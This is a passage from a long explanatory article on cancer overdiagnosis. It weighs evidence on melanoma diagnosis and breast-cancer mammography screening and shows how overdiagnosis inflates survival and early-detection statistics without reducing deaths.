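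Doctors have legal and financial reasons to biopsy when in doubt. They can be sued for missing a melanoma but rarely are for doing an unnecessary biopsy. Mazer told Undark that skin biopsies have historically paid very well, and that American law lets dermatologists profit from the laboratory work on their own samples, though it forbids doctors to profit from most referrals. Nobody in this debate has measured how much of the increase in biopsies these incentives caused.

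### Where pathologists draw the line

There are no definitive criteria for diagnosing a melanoma that hasn't spread. Pathologists judge the shape and arrangement of the cells under a microscope, and there is evidence that their judgment has shifted over time.

*Increased diagnosis of thin superficial spreading melanomas* (2012) describes a test at Massachusetts General Hospital of whether the bar for diagnosing melanoma had dropped. The researchers retrieved 40 slides from 1988–1990, 11 originally diagnosed as thin melanoma and 29 as severely atypical moles, which look worrying but are not classed as cancer. Nine pathologists reread the slides in 2008–2009 without knowing the original diagnoses. On average, they called 18 of the 40 melanoma.

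Elder's summary of this study says that about a third of the old moles were rediagnosed as melanomas. The published figures suggest a smaller shift. Seven extra melanomas among 29 moles is about a quarter, and only four moles were reclassified by a majority of the readers. The shift towards melanoma is clearer than its size, because a majority upheld each of the 11 original melanoma diagnoses. The readers had one slide per case, no patient history and only two possible answers, and most of the cases were borderline, so the result does not apply to moles in general.

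Pathologists also disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. The largest American study of this began after Joann Elmore, a physician, had a skin biopsy and received three interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. For *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues recruited 187 pathologists and gave each 48 slides from a pool of 240. At least eight months later, 118 of them unknowingly read glass slides from the same set again. The team sorted the answers into five classes of increasing severity and compared them with the consensus of three specialists.

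| Class | Typical diagnosis | Same pathologist chose the same class again | Pathologists matched the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 76.7% | 92% |
| II | Moderately atypical mole | 35.2% | 25% |
| III | Severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 59.5% | 40% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 63.2% | 43% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 82.6% | 72% |

Elmore and colleagues chose many difficult cases, but in ordinary practice 83% of these biopsies are class I. After weighting their results to match that mix, they estimated that specialists would confirm 83% of all diagnoses, move 8% to a lower class and move 9% to a higher one. Medicine Matters reports that specialists would confirm only 35% of class III diagnoses and 51% of class IV, the classes at issue here.

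Since the errors in the two directions nearly cancel, disagreement alone would not inflate the number of melanomas diagnosed. But the standard for judging those errors is the specialists' opinion, and their own threshold may have moved. Elder reports that in the same research project, skin specialists were more likely than general pathologists to call a borderline lesion a thin melanoma. If specialists have lowered their threshold the most, a panel of them will confirm diagnoses that pathologists in 1988 would have rejected.

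Even highly experienced pathologists disagree. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight experts, with a median of 34 years in practice, to read 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 424 lesions, and at least five agreed on 720. They were unanimous on 30 of the 37 melanomas thicker than 4 mm, but on only 23 of the 103 invasive melanomas of 1 mm or less and 10 of the 73 melanomas in situ. One expert diagnosed melanoma in situ in 4.7% of all the lesions, and another in 18.6%.

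When the German panel overruled the hospital's own pathologist, it removed a melanoma diagnosis from 41 lesions and added one to fewer than 20. The specialists in the American study did not lean toward benign diagnoses in this way. In both studies, pathologists disagreed more over in-situ and very thin melanomas than over thick ones. These early melanomas account for most of the increase in diagnoses, and their disputed labels also go into training data for AI.

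This disagreement makes overdiagnosis of melanoma harder to separate from misdiagnosis, because a second pathologist may overrule the first and a third may disagree with the second. Elder distinguishes overdetection (finding harmless lesions that meet the criteria for melanoma) from overdefinition (widening the criteria to include lesions that pathologists used to call moles). Either one raises the number of diagnoses without any change in the lesions people have.

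Elder believes that many thin melanomas are not biologically malignant and proposes calling those with the least risk "melanocytic neoplasm of low malignant potential". He cites a group of almost 1,000 patients under 44 with thin melanomas as direct evidence of overdiagnosis, because none of them died of the disease within seven years. But doctors treat melanomas by cutting them out, which weakens this evidence because the treatment may explain why the patients survived.

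### How many melanomas are overdiagnosed?

To estimate the overdiagnosed share, researchers must first work out how much of the rise in diagnoses reflects a real increase in disease. They can use death rates for this if they account for better treatment. Adamson, Suarez and Welch estimated the effect of better treatment using data on Black Americans, because melanoma is rare in Black people and doctors screen them less. Between 1975 and 2014, Black Americans' rate of melanoma diagnosis rose by less than 25%, while their melanoma mortality fell by about 25%. The researchers attributed the fall in mortality to better medical care.

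They then estimated that, without that improvement, deaths would have risen by 60% in White women and more than doubled in White men, and they took these figures as the true increase in the disease. By 2014, diagnoses in White women had reached 4.0 times their 1975 level. If the disease itself had reached only 1.6 times that level, then 2.4 of every 4.0 diagnoses, or about 60%, were overdiagnoses. The published estimates for that year are 59% for White women, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 70%, and 60% for White men, with a range of 32% to 75%.

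The method assumes that medical care improved as much for White patients as for Black patients, which is doubtful. Melanoma in Black people often grows on the palms, the soles or under the nails, and doctors tend to find it later. In *Differences in Thickness-Specific Incidence and Factors Associated With Cutaneous Melanoma*, 20.7% of tumours in Black patients were thicker than 4 mm, compared with 6.3% in White patients. White patients may also have had better access to new treatments and, because doctors checked their skin more often, gained more from early removal of dangerous melanomas. If care helped White patients more, the true rise in disease was larger than estimated and overdiagnosis was smaller.

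Better care would have to have prevented far more deaths than assumed to overturn the conclusion. Suppose that care, including early removal, had halved melanoma deaths among White patients instead of cutting them by a quarter. Without that care, there would have been twice as many deaths as observed, which implies that the true occurrence of melanoma rose to 2.0 times its 1975 level in women and 3.0 times in men. Diagnoses rose to 4.0 and 6.0 times, so about half of the melanomas would still be overdiagnosed. For none to be overdiagnosed, care would have had to prevent about three-quarters of deaths by 2014, when the new drugs were only beginning to have an effect.

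Adamson told Dermatology Times that the comparison with Black Americans was a limitation of the 2022 study, and he has since used another method. In *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA*, Adamson, Naik and colleagues (2024) calculated White Americans' lifetime chance of a melanoma diagnosis. After adjusting for longer lives and changes in risk factors, they found that it rose from 3.2% in 1975 to 6.4% in 2018 for men, and from 1.6% to 4.5% for women. Lead time matters less here because an earlier diagnosis does not add to the number of people diagnosed over a lifetime.

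If the whole increase is counted as overdiagnosis, 49.7% of melanomas in White men and 64.6% in White women were overdiagnosed, or about 83,000 people in 2018. The same study estimates that 85% to 90% of in-situ melanomas were overdiagnosed. That figure is less certain, because the extra in-situ cases also include lesions that would have become invasive if doctors hadn't removed them early.

An Australian study that used a different method from the 2022 paper put the overdiagnosed share at 54% to 58%, according to The Hospitalist (2022). *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites a review of 28 studies with estimates from 29% to 60%. The share depends on the method, but even the lowest estimate is more than a quarter of cases.

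### Sun exposure, thick tumours and early removal

Dermatologists have long blamed the rise on ultraviolet light from the sun and tanning beds. Welch, Mazer and Adamson argue that the link is too weak to produce a sixfold increase. According to figures Science-Based Medicine takes from their article, the risk of melanoma is about twice as high in people with a history of sunburn and 1.2 times as high in people who have ever used a tanning bed. Even if nobody had been sunburnt in the 1970s and everybody had been since, the rate would only have doubled.

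Martin Weinstock, a Brown University dermatologist who co-wrote Elmore's study, accepts that there is some overdiagnosis but is certain that the disease has increased too. He told Undark that the risk figures rely on people's memories of their time in the sun. His objection is reasonable, because if people misremember at random, the studies will underestimate the danger of sunlight. However, patients looking for an explanation may also exaggerate their exposure, which has the opposite effect. A true doubling of the disease would leave most of a sixfold rise unexplained, but it would fit the increase in deaths among White men.

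A rise in thick tumours is further evidence of real disease. Between 2010 and 2018, the overall rate of invasive melanoma in the United States did not increase significantly, but the rate of tumours thicker than 4 mm rose. Poorer patients and those from minority groups were more likely to have such tumours at diagnosis. The researchers, whose conclusions appear in The ASCO Post, argue that overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the rise, since the rate of thin melanomas was stable over the same years. They are probably right, because thick tumours are seldom harmless. However, the finding does not explain the much larger rise in thin melanomas over the previous decades. It is also disappointing for early detection, which should have made thick tumours rarer.

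The dermatologists' main argument is that early removal saves lives. Jeffrey Weber, a melanoma specialist at New York University, told The Hospitalist that surgeons now cure many early melanomas, "and that hardly constitutes overdiagnosis". But cure rates can't show whether melanoma is overdiagnosed, because a patient with a harmless lesion also counts as cured. In MDedge's article, his colleague Jennifer Stein makes the more practical point that doctors treat all in-situ melanomas because they can't predict which ones will become aggressive.

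Thiers calls removal "a small price to pay for peace of mind". He is largely right about the harm to the skin itself, since removing a thin melanoma usually does far less damage than removing a thyroid. Other harms last longer. Adamson told Undark that a melanoma diagnosis can prevent people from getting life insurance, and that some of his patients feel guilty or give up time outdoors. Elder cites a study in which most survivors of localised melanoma, including those with in-situ disease, had a strong fear of recurrence. Weinstock thinks that excess biopsies and misleading diagnoses are acceptable if they reduce deaths, so the dispute is largely about whether they do.

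### Does screening everyone prevent deaths?

A comparison of screened and unscreened patients in the United States offers some support for screening. Medicom reports that, after adjustment for age, sex and race, screened patients were 2.6 times as likely to be diagnosed with melanoma in situ and 1.8 times as likely to be diagnosed with thin invasive melanoma. Their rate of melanomas thicker than 4 mm was somewhat lower, at 2.7 compared with 3.3 in the unscreened group. In the unadjusted rates, screened patients had about 40 more early melanomas for every one fewer thick melanoma. This ratio doesn't reliably measure either benefit or overdiagnosis, because some of the early cases were dangerous cancers found sooner and people who accept screening may differ from those who don't.

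In 2003 and 2004, doctors in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein screened about 360,000 people for skin cancer, roughly a fifth of eligible adults. Within five years, melanoma mortality in the state had fallen by almost half. In 2008, Germany began offering a skin check every two years to everyone aged 35 and over. Over the next five years, national melanoma mortality did not fall, and the rate in Schleswig-Holstein climbed back towards its earlier level. The initial drop was also hard to attribute to screening, because checking a fifth of adults could hardly halve deaths unless the people at greatest risk were much more likely to come forward.

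The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on screening, considers the evidence insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of skin checks in adults without symptoms, so it neither recommends screening nor advises against it. Lin described this position in 2021, and the panel repeated it in 2023. Welch, Mazer and Adamson want population-wide screening to stop, arguing that a sixfold rise in diagnoses has had no apparent effect on mortality.

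They would still screen people at high risk, who most dermatologists agree have the most to gain, but it is hard to decide whom to include. Skin colour strongly affects risk. Practical Dermatology's *More Screening Won't Solve Racial Disparities in Melanoma Outcomes* reports that doctors must screen 373 White patients to find one melanoma, compared with more than 12,000 patients from racial and ethnic minorities, although the second figure rests on a single melanoma found by screening. Among White people, the number and appearance of moles best predict risk. But David Polsky, another New York University dermatologist, told MDedge that at least half of melanoma patients would not count as high-risk by the appearance of their moles, so a programme limited to people with unusual moles would miss them.

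## Breast cancer: a screening programme with both benefit and overdiagnosis

Randomised trials have tested whether screening for breast cancer saves lives, but not whether screening for thyroid cancer or melanoma does. In most of the breast cancer trials, women invited to mammography, an X-ray examination of the breasts, were less likely to die of the disease. Mammography also finds cancers that would never have caused harm. The value of screening depends on the balance between deaths prevented and overdiagnosis, and researchers disagree about the size of both.

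### What the trials found

In a screening trial, researchers randomly assign some women to receive invitations to mammography, then compare breast cancer deaths between the invited and uninvited groups. The invited group includes women who never attend, so the measured effect is smaller than the effect of attending. The review *Extending the Age Range in Mammography Screening* (2025) describes eight such trials in Europe and North America between the 1960s and the 1990s. The trials offered two to nine rounds of screening to women aged 39 to 74 and followed them for 6 to 30 years.

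*The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, includes a pooled analysis of ten trials in women aged 50 to 69. Breast cancer mortality was 23% lower among women invited to screening, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 34%.

The absolute benefit is easier to weigh against harm. An independent British panel reviewed the trials in 2012, using a baseline in which about 21 of every 1,000 women aged 50 would die of breast cancer between the ages of 55 and 79 without screening. *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme* (Dibden, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that inviting 235 women for 20 years prevents one death, or about 4 of the 21 deaths per 1,000 women. Among women who attend, the panel estimated one death prevented per 180, or between 5 and 6 per 1,000.

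The best-known critic of the trials is Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish physician who worked at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, part of a network that reviews medical evidence. In 2000, he and Ole Olsen examined eight trials and judged the randomisation inconsistent in half of them, according to *One-third of breast cancers overdiagnosed, European study finds*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The trials they considered adequately randomised showed no benefit, with mortality 4% higher in the group invited to screening (range: 16% lower to 27% higher). In the other trials, mortality was 25% lower in the invited group. A later Cochrane review split the trials in the same way and found reductions of 7% in the adequately randomised trials and 29% in the others.

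The range around the 7% figure runs from a 21% reduction to a 9% increase, so it just includes the 20% reduction behind the British panel's estimate. The trials that Gøtzsche trusts therefore neither prove a benefit nor rule out a worthwhile one. In *Why mammography screening doesn't and cannot work*, he also argues from the sizes and stages of the tumours that the trials were considerably biased in favour of screening. Supporters of screening distrust different trials. Dibden and colleagues point to reports that randomisation was subverted in the Canadian trials, which are among those the Cochrane reviewers accept. If the reports are right, the panel's estimate of benefit is too low.

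A stricter test would be whether screened women live longer overall, but the trials were poorly suited to measuring this. Breast cancer killed only 1.9% of the women in Dibden and colleagues' British cohort over as long as 33 years, so even a large cut in those deaths would barely change the total number of deaths. *About cancer screenings and saving lives* (2024) cites an estimate that a trial would need more than 16 years of follow-up to detect a fall in deaths from all causes.

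### Screening or better treatment?

Treatment has improved since the trials, which reduces how much screening can add. If doctors can cure a cancer after a woman notices a lump, finding it two years earlier helps her little. Today's falling death rates are therefore a poor measure of what screening achieves.

Among American women aged 40 and over, breast cancer mortality fell by 28% over roughly three decades, from 71 to 51 deaths per 100,000. Seven modelling groups attributed between 28% and 65% of the fall to screening and the rest to treatment. *Effect of Three Decades of Screening Mammography on Breast-Cancer Incidence* (Bleyer and Welch, 2012) argues that screening's share was at the bottom of that range. Mortality fell by 42% in women under 40, who are rarely screened. In women 40 and over, late-stage diagnoses fell by only 8 per 100,000 while deaths fell by 20, and the rate of cancers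 that had already spread to distant organs did not change. Welch's group later attributed at least two-thirds of the fall to treatment (AuntMinnie, *NEJM: treatment, not screening, cuts breast cancer deaths*).

Treatment probably played a large role, but these arguments don't establish exactly how large. Younger women's cancers may respond differently to new drugs. Screening can also save a life without changing a cancer's stage, if it finds a tumour when two lymph nodes are affected instead of ten. And the estimate of a small drop in late-stage cancer assumes that the disease did not become more common. Bleyer and Welch estimate that screening averted 67,000 late-stage diagnoses over 30 years if the underlying rate was constant, but 410,000 under the assumptions most favourable to mammography.

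Public awareness also makes the effect of screening harder to measure, because women in Denmark were already going to the doctor sooner. Gøtzsche points out that the average breast tumour there shrank from 33 mm to 24 mm in the decade after 1978–79, before screening began.

Dibden and colleagues used the gradual introduction of screening in England and Wales between 1988 and 1994 to try to separate these effects. They followed 2.5 million women, counting each as uninvited until her first invitation. Breast cancer mortality was 28% lower among invited women and 33% lower among those who attended, which implies one death prevented for every 168 women invited or 118 to 136 screened.

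More than half of the 28% comes from statistical adjustment, since the unadjusted difference was 13%. The researchers had to adjust for large differences in age and period. On average, they observed uninvited women at age 55 in 1990 and invited women at age 67 in 2005, when the women were at higher risk but treatment was better. The same kind of adjustment turned a 41% excess of breast cancer diagnoses among invited women into a 6% deficit. Screening should not lower the total number of diagnoses, so that adjustment probably removed too much. If the adjustment for deaths also removed too much, the true benefit is smaller than 28%. The result is still in line with the trials, which did not need such corrections.

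### Counting extra cancers in trials

The most direct way to measure overdiagnosis is to keep following a trial's participants after screening stops, as the Mayo Clinic did for lung cancer, and see how much of the screened group's excess of diagnoses remains.

This works only if neither group has much screening afterwards. If the control group starts having mammograms, some of its members will be overdiagnosed too, which hides part of the excess. If the invited group continues to have more mammograms, part of the excess will still be due to early diagnosis.

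The British panel used the difference in cancer incidence between the two groups in three selected trials to estimate that 11% of all cancers diagnosed in women invited to screening were overdiagnosed. *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (2022), by Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, reports objections that these trials have major methodological problems when used to estimate overdiagnosis.

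In the Malmö trial in Sweden, one of the trials with the longest follow-up, the group allocated to screening had 10% more breast cancers than the control group 15 years after the trial ended. Welch and two colleagues calculated that this excess was about a quarter of the cancers found by mammography. A later, refined analysis of the trial estimated overdiagnosis at 1%.

Sisse Helle Njor of the University of Southern Denmark and her colleagues reanalysed the combined trial data in 2026 and concluded that the extra cancers could be compatible with overdiagnosis of less than 5%, well below the 30% to 50% that some earlier analyses suggested. As Khusainov reports in the Russian outlet Medical Insider (2026), they stress that overdiagnosis may still occur, but that earlier estimates must take account of how long the trials followed women and what screening the women had later.

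### Comparing national trends

Bleyer and Welch used American cancer registries, which cover far more women than any trial. They compared rates of early-stage and late-stage diagnosis in 1976–1978, before mammography was common, with those in 2006–2008. If screening finds dangerous cancers early, each extra early-stage diagnosis should eventually mean one fewer late-stage diagnosis.

| Stage at diagnosis, women aged 40 and over | Per 100,000 in 1976–1978 | Per 100,000 in 2006–2008 |
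|---|---|---|
| DCIS | 7 | 56 |
| Invasive, confined to the breast | 105 | 178 |
| Spread to nearby tissue or lymph nodes | 85 | 78 |
| Spread to distant organs | 17 | 17 |

Early-stage diagnoses rose by 122 per 100,000 and late-stage diagnoses fell by 8, so 114 of the additional early diagnoses were not matched by a fall in late-stage disease. Bleyer and Welch then removed a temporary rise that they attributed to hormone-replacement therapy, and allowed for a real increase in breast cancer of 0.25% a year, the trend in women under 40. Their best estimate was that 31% of all breast cancers diagnosed in 2008, in more than 70,000 women, were overdiagnosed. Doubling the assumed growth to 0.5% a year lowered the figure to 26%, and also assuming a higher starting rate of late-stage disease lowered it to 22%.

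The method depends on how fast breast cancer incidence would have risen without screening, which nobody can observe. Before mammography there were 214 diagnoses per 100,000, and three decades later there were 328. By simple arithmetic, the overdiagnosed share falls to about 12% if incidence would have risen by 1% a year without screening, and it nearly disappears at 1.4% a year.

Bleyer and Welch reply that such growth should have produced more cancers with distant spread, but there was no increase. Screening could have hidden an increase by catching cancers before they spread. But with growth of 1.4% a year, screening would have had to offset the growth throughout the period, preventing about a third of distant-stage diagnoses by the end. Such a close match seems unlikely, though slower growth partly hidden by screening is plausible.

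Denmark has a comparison group that the United States lacks. *Breast cancer mortality and overdiagnosis after implementation of population-based screening in Denmark* (Lynge, Beau and colleagues, 2020) explains that two regions, with about 20% of Danish women, began screening up to 17 years before the rest of the country. In *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (2009), Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche compared unadjusted rates in screened and unscreened areas and found 35% overdiagnosis in women aged 50 to 69. In 2017, a team led by Jørgensen again estimated overdiagnosis at about a third and found no measurable drop in advanced tumours, according to AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening* (2017). The unscreened regions remove much of the guesswork about the underlying trend. However, a comparison made while women are still being screened counts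 cancers that were only diagnosed earlier as extra cases, unless researchers also measure the later drop in diagnoses among older women.

### Modelling how tumours grow

A third approach is to try to reconstruct what happens before diagnosis. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 35,986 American women who had 82,677 mammograms in total. Doctors diagnosed 718 breast cancers, 645 through screening and 73 between screens or after the last one.

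These records give indirect evidence of how tumours grow. If tumours are detectable for years before they cause symptoms, a first mammogram will find many of them, and few will cause symptoms soon after a clear result. Tumours that never progress build up before the first screen and never cause symptoms. The researchers looked for the combination of tumour onset, growth time, share of non-progressive tumours and test sensitivity that best reproduced the women's records. In the best fit, progressive tumours were detectable for an average of 6.6 years before symptoms, screening found 81% of the cancers present, and 4.5% of tumours would never progress.

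They then used life tables to estimate how many women would die of something else before their tumour caused symptoms. For screening every two years from age 50 to 74, 15.4% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed (uncertainty range 9.4% to 26.5%). Tumours that would never progress made up 6.1 percentage points. The other 9.3 points came from growing tumours in women who would have died of another cause first. This second group accounts for more cases with age, so the overdiagnosed share rises from 11.5% at a first screen at 50 to 23.6% at a last screen at 74. Annual screening gave nearly the same share, 14.6%, because most tumours remain detectable for much longer than two years.

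The estimate's weak point is the share of harmless tumours, which is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1% to 14.8%. More than half of the women had only one mammogram, and there were too few cancers to model DCIS and invasive disease separately. Ryser and colleagues calculate only a 1% chance that overdiagnosis exceeds 30%, but this assumes that their model describes tumour growth correctly. A version of the model in which every tumour eventually progresses still gives an overdiagnosis rate of 10.9%, purely because some women die of other causes first.

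### A worked example from England

Blyuss and colleagues estimated a much lower share from individual screening records. They compared 57,493 English women diagnosed with breast cancer in 2010 or 2011 with 105,653 women of the same age from the same screening areas. In the year after a mammogram, women were 2.34 times as likely to be diagnosed as women who had never been screened. In the second year they were 0.40 times as likely, because screening had already found many of the cancers. The difference disappeared after about seven years.

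The researchers combined these ratios with national statistics to estimate how many cancers doctors would diagnose at each age in two groups of 100,000 women, one screened by mammogram every three years from age 50 to 68 and the other not screened. Their yearly figures show how much the estimate of overdiagnosis depends on when counting stops and what the excess cancers in the screened group are divided by. The last column of the table divides the excess by the roughly 5,650 cancers that seven rounds of screening would detect, based on the researchers' estimate that screening finds 8 of every 11 cancers in women who attend.

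| Counting stops at age | Extra cancers in the screened group | Share of all its cancers so far | Share of screen-detected cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68, the year of the last screen | 1,352 | 18% | 24% |
| 72 | 604 | 7% | 11% |
| 77 | 225 | 2% | 4% |

Every row describes the same women and tumours, but the percentage ranges from 2% to 24%. Most of the excess at 68 comes from earlier diagnosis, and it disappears over the following years as cancers in the unscreened group are diagnosed. The choice of denominator then nearly doubles the final figure.

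The published estimate is that 3.7% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, or 2.6 for every 1,000 women who attend all their screens. This estimate uses an excess of 261 cancers, but the correct figure is 225. The article subtracts 9,437.8 unscreened cancers, while its yearly figures add up to 9,473.8, apparently because two digits were swapped. Correcting this lowers the estimate to 3.2%, a small change compared with the uncertainty range of 0.8% to 17.4%.

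A correction for self-selection matters more. Women who accept screening may have a higher risk of breast cancer to begin with. Women whose last mammogram was more than nine years earlier had odds of diagnosis 1.05 times those of women never screened, and Blyuss and colleagues attributed that difference to self-selection. Without the correction, the overdiagnosis estimate rises to 9.5% of screen-detected cancers, or nearly 7 per 1,000 women. The range around 1.05 is 0.99 to 1.11, so the data are consistent with no self-selection effect or one about twice as large.

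### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Evidence | Overdiagnosed | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Independent Panel (2012) | Three randomised trials | 11% | All breast cancers in invited women |
| Bleyer and Welch | American trends, 1976–2008 | 31% | All breast cancers in women aged 40 and over |
| Ryser and colleagues | Growth model, screening every two years to age 74 | 15.4% | Screen-detected cancers |
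| Blyuss and colleagues | English records, screening every three years to age 70 | 3.7% | Screen-detected cancers |

The estimates differ more when expressed as a share of screen-detected cancers. According to survey data that Bleyer and Welch cite, screening found about 60% of American breast cancers in the early 2000s. Their estimate of overdiagnosis, 31% of all breast cancers, would therefore be roughly half of screen-detected cancers, compared with 15% in Ryser and colleagues' model and 4% in England.

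The difference between the two lower estimates may not be real. Their uncertainty ranges overlap between 9.4% and 17.4%, and we would expect more overdiagnosis in a programme that continues to age 74, when more women are close to dying of other causes. Bleyer and Welch's estimate is harder to reconcile with these two. The difference comes mainly from the assumed rate of breast cancer without screening, which Bleyer and Welch project across three decades, whereas Blyuss and colleagues compare women of the same age in the same years. The English study's approach is more reliable on this point, though it has to correct for differences between women who choose to attend screening and those who don't.

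### DCIS

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns DCIS, in which the abnormal cells have not left the milk ducts. Doctors rarely found it before mammography. In the American figures, DCIS diagnoses rose eightfold, accounting for 50 of the 122 extra early-stage diagnoses per 100,000 women. DCIS now makes up about a fifth of the cancers that screening detects.

Some DCIS becomes invasive cancer and some never does, and doctors can't tell with confidence which will happen in a particular woman. Surgeons normally remove it, so doctors have rarely observed what it does if left alone. Researchers are now trying to find out through trials that monitor women with low-risk DCIS.

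Researchers rely on very different assumptions about DCIS. Ryser and colleagues cite evidence that 70% to 80% of it never progresses or grows very slowly. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* (2026) uses a Dutch model to estimate that 27.0% of screen-detected DCIS is overdiagnosed after two years of follow-up and 19.6% after 25. The share differs surprisingly little by grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look. After 25 years, it is 23.6% for the lowest grade and 17.5% for the highest.

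If DCIS makes up a fifth of screen-detected cancers and three-quarters of it is harmless, overdiagnosed DCIS accounts for 15% of screen-detected cancers. If only a fifth of it is harmless, the figure is 4%. These figures happen to match the American and English overdiagnosis estimates for all breast cancers. Uncertainty about how much DCIS is harmless is therefore large enough to explain the difference between the two estimates, though it may not be the actual cause.

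Ryser and colleagues suggest on this basis that overdiagnosis of invasive cancer may be uncommon. But Bleyer and Welch found that about half of their excess was invasive cancer even when they counted every case of DCIS as overdiagnosed, which would make 20% of all invasive breast cancers overdiagnosed. Autopsy evidence supports Ryser and colleagues' view, since pathologists who examined the breast more closely found far more in-situ cancer but no more invasive cancer.

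If removing DCIS often prevented later invasive cancer, invasive diagnoses should have fallen. In the American data they rose from 207 to 273 per 100,000. This is weak evidence against prevention, because mammography was also detecting more small invasive cancers over the same period.

The uncertainty matters because treatment can be severe. *Use of Mastectomy for Overdiagnosed Breast Cancer in the United States* found that 27.4% of American women aged 40 and over diagnosed with DCIS in 2013 had a breast removed. The share was almost the same among women with stage I invasive cancer. Others have part of the breast removed, often with radiotherapy or years of hormone treatment.

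### The claim that overdiagnosis is a myth

The radiologist Daniel Kopans has called overdiagnosis "a myth that has been created by a handful of individuals" who don't provide care for women with breast cancer. The thoracic surgeon Frederic Grannis quotes and defends this view in *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (2026). Grannis argues that screening is supposed to raise diagnoses at first, and that an effective programme should produce rising incidence with falling mortality. He also notes that high estimates have been wrong before. Welch and others suggested in 2007 that as many as 80% of lung cancers found by CT screening might be overdiagnosed, but a large American trial later found only 1% more lung cancers in the group that had CT scans.

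Better evidence for this side comes from studies that follow individual women for many years. Dibden and colleagues followed women for at least five years after screening ended and found 2% to 4% more breast cancers in those who had attended than in those who had not been invited. Njor's reanalysis and the later Malmö estimate are also below 5%. Dibden and colleagues cite a review by Chaltiel and Hill that found that estimates from population totals tend to be inflated, while those from individual screening records are much smaller. If the high figures mostly result from short follow-up and mistaken baselines, overdiagnosis may affect a few women per thousand.

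This is a good argument that overdiagnosis accounts for less than a third of breast cancers, but not that there is none. Blyuss and colleagues accept that screening must cause some overdiagnosis, because some women will die of other causes before their cancer would have caused symptoms. Grannis himself ends by referring to the "real risk" of overdiagnosis. Whether it exists doesn't depend on the profession of the people who study it.

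The lowest estimates also have problems. The 2% to 4% figure depends on the adjustment that implausibly made breast cancer rarer among invited women. It also comes from an early programme that took a single film X-ray of each breast and stopped screening women at age 64. Dibden and colleagues say that today's more sensitive digital mammograms, offered up to age 70, may cause slightly more overdiagnosis.

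### Benefit and harm per 1,000 women

The British panel's figures imply that screening prevents about 4 deaths per 1,000 women invited. About 97 in 1,000 English women are diagnosed with breast cancer between the ages of 50 and 77. If 11% of those diagnoses were overdiagnoses, that would be about 11 women per 1,000, or between two and three for each death prevented.

The newer English studies reverse that ratio. Dibden and colleagues' results imply 6 deaths prevented per 1,000 women invited. Blyuss and colleagues estimate about 2 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women invited, or 5 without their correction for self-selection. Applying the American model's 15.4% to English detection rates gives an intermediate result of about 9 overdiagnosed women per 1,000 who attend, against roughly 6 to 8 deaths prevented. These comparisons are rough because they combine studies of different periods and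 programmes. All of them show a much better balance than thyroid screening in Korea, where no clear reduction in deaths offset the overdiagnosis.

Current guidelines reflect that judgment, although they differ in detail. Wang and colleagues list recommendations for women at average risk:

| Country and year of guidance | Ages | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, updated 2025 | 50–74 invited, others from 40 by choice | 2 years |
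| Canada, 2024 draft | 50–74 suggested, 40–49 by preference | 2–3 years |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 50–71, older by request | 3 years |
| United States, Preventive Services Task Force, 2024 | 40–74 | 2 years |
| United States, National Comprehensive Cancer Network, 2025 | From 40 | 1 year |

The upper age limit matters most for overdiagnosis because the share of screen-detected cancers that are overdiagnosed doubles between ages 50 and 74, according to Ryser and colleagues. The Canadian draft guideline suggests not screening women aged 75 and older.

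AgeX, an English trial, is testing one extra screen for women slightly below or above the usual screening ages of 50 to 70. The University of Oxford, which runs the trial, says it will measure both breast cancer deaths and diagnoses of cancers that were not life-threatening. The researchers plan a first mortality report for 2027–28 and a final one for 2032–33.

Screening technology is changing faster than trials can measure its effect on deaths. In the German TOSYMA trial, reported in October 2026, nearly 100,000 women aged 50 to 70 had either standard mammography or a three-dimensional version that images the breast in thin slices. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) reports that the three-dimensional test found a larger share of cancers at the screening visit. If the additional cancers were dangerous, fewer invasive cancers should have appeared in the two years after a normal result.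 The rate was 24% lower with the three-dimensional test, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how many of the additional cancers needed to be found.

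## Why survival and detection figures improve when deaths do not fall

Cancer programmes usually report how many cancers they found, what share were at an early stage and how many patients were alive five years later. Overdiagnosis improves all of these figures without changing the number of deaths in the population, because it adds patients who were never going to die of their cancer.

### A worked example

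*Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose doctors diagnose progressive cancer in 1,000 people who have symptoms, and 400 of them are alive five years later. Five-year survival is 40%. Now suppose screening finds those 1,000 cancers plus 2,000 that would never have progressed. All 2,000 overdiagnosed people are alive after five years, so 2,400 of the 3,000 patients survive and five-year survival doubles to 80%. The same 600 people still die.

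The other common measures change in the same way. The table assumes that doctors find 300 of the 1,000 progressive cancers at an early stage, with or without screening, and that all the overdiagnosed cancers are early-stage.

| Measure | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share found early | 30% | 77% |
| Five-year survival | 40% | 80% |
| Case fatality over five years | 60% | 20% |
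| Late-stage cancers | 700 | 700 |
| Deaths over five years | 600 | 600 |

Overdiagnosis lowers case fatality, the share of diagnosed people who die of the disease, because it adds patients without adding deaths. The drop in Korean thyroid cancer diagnoses raised case fatality.

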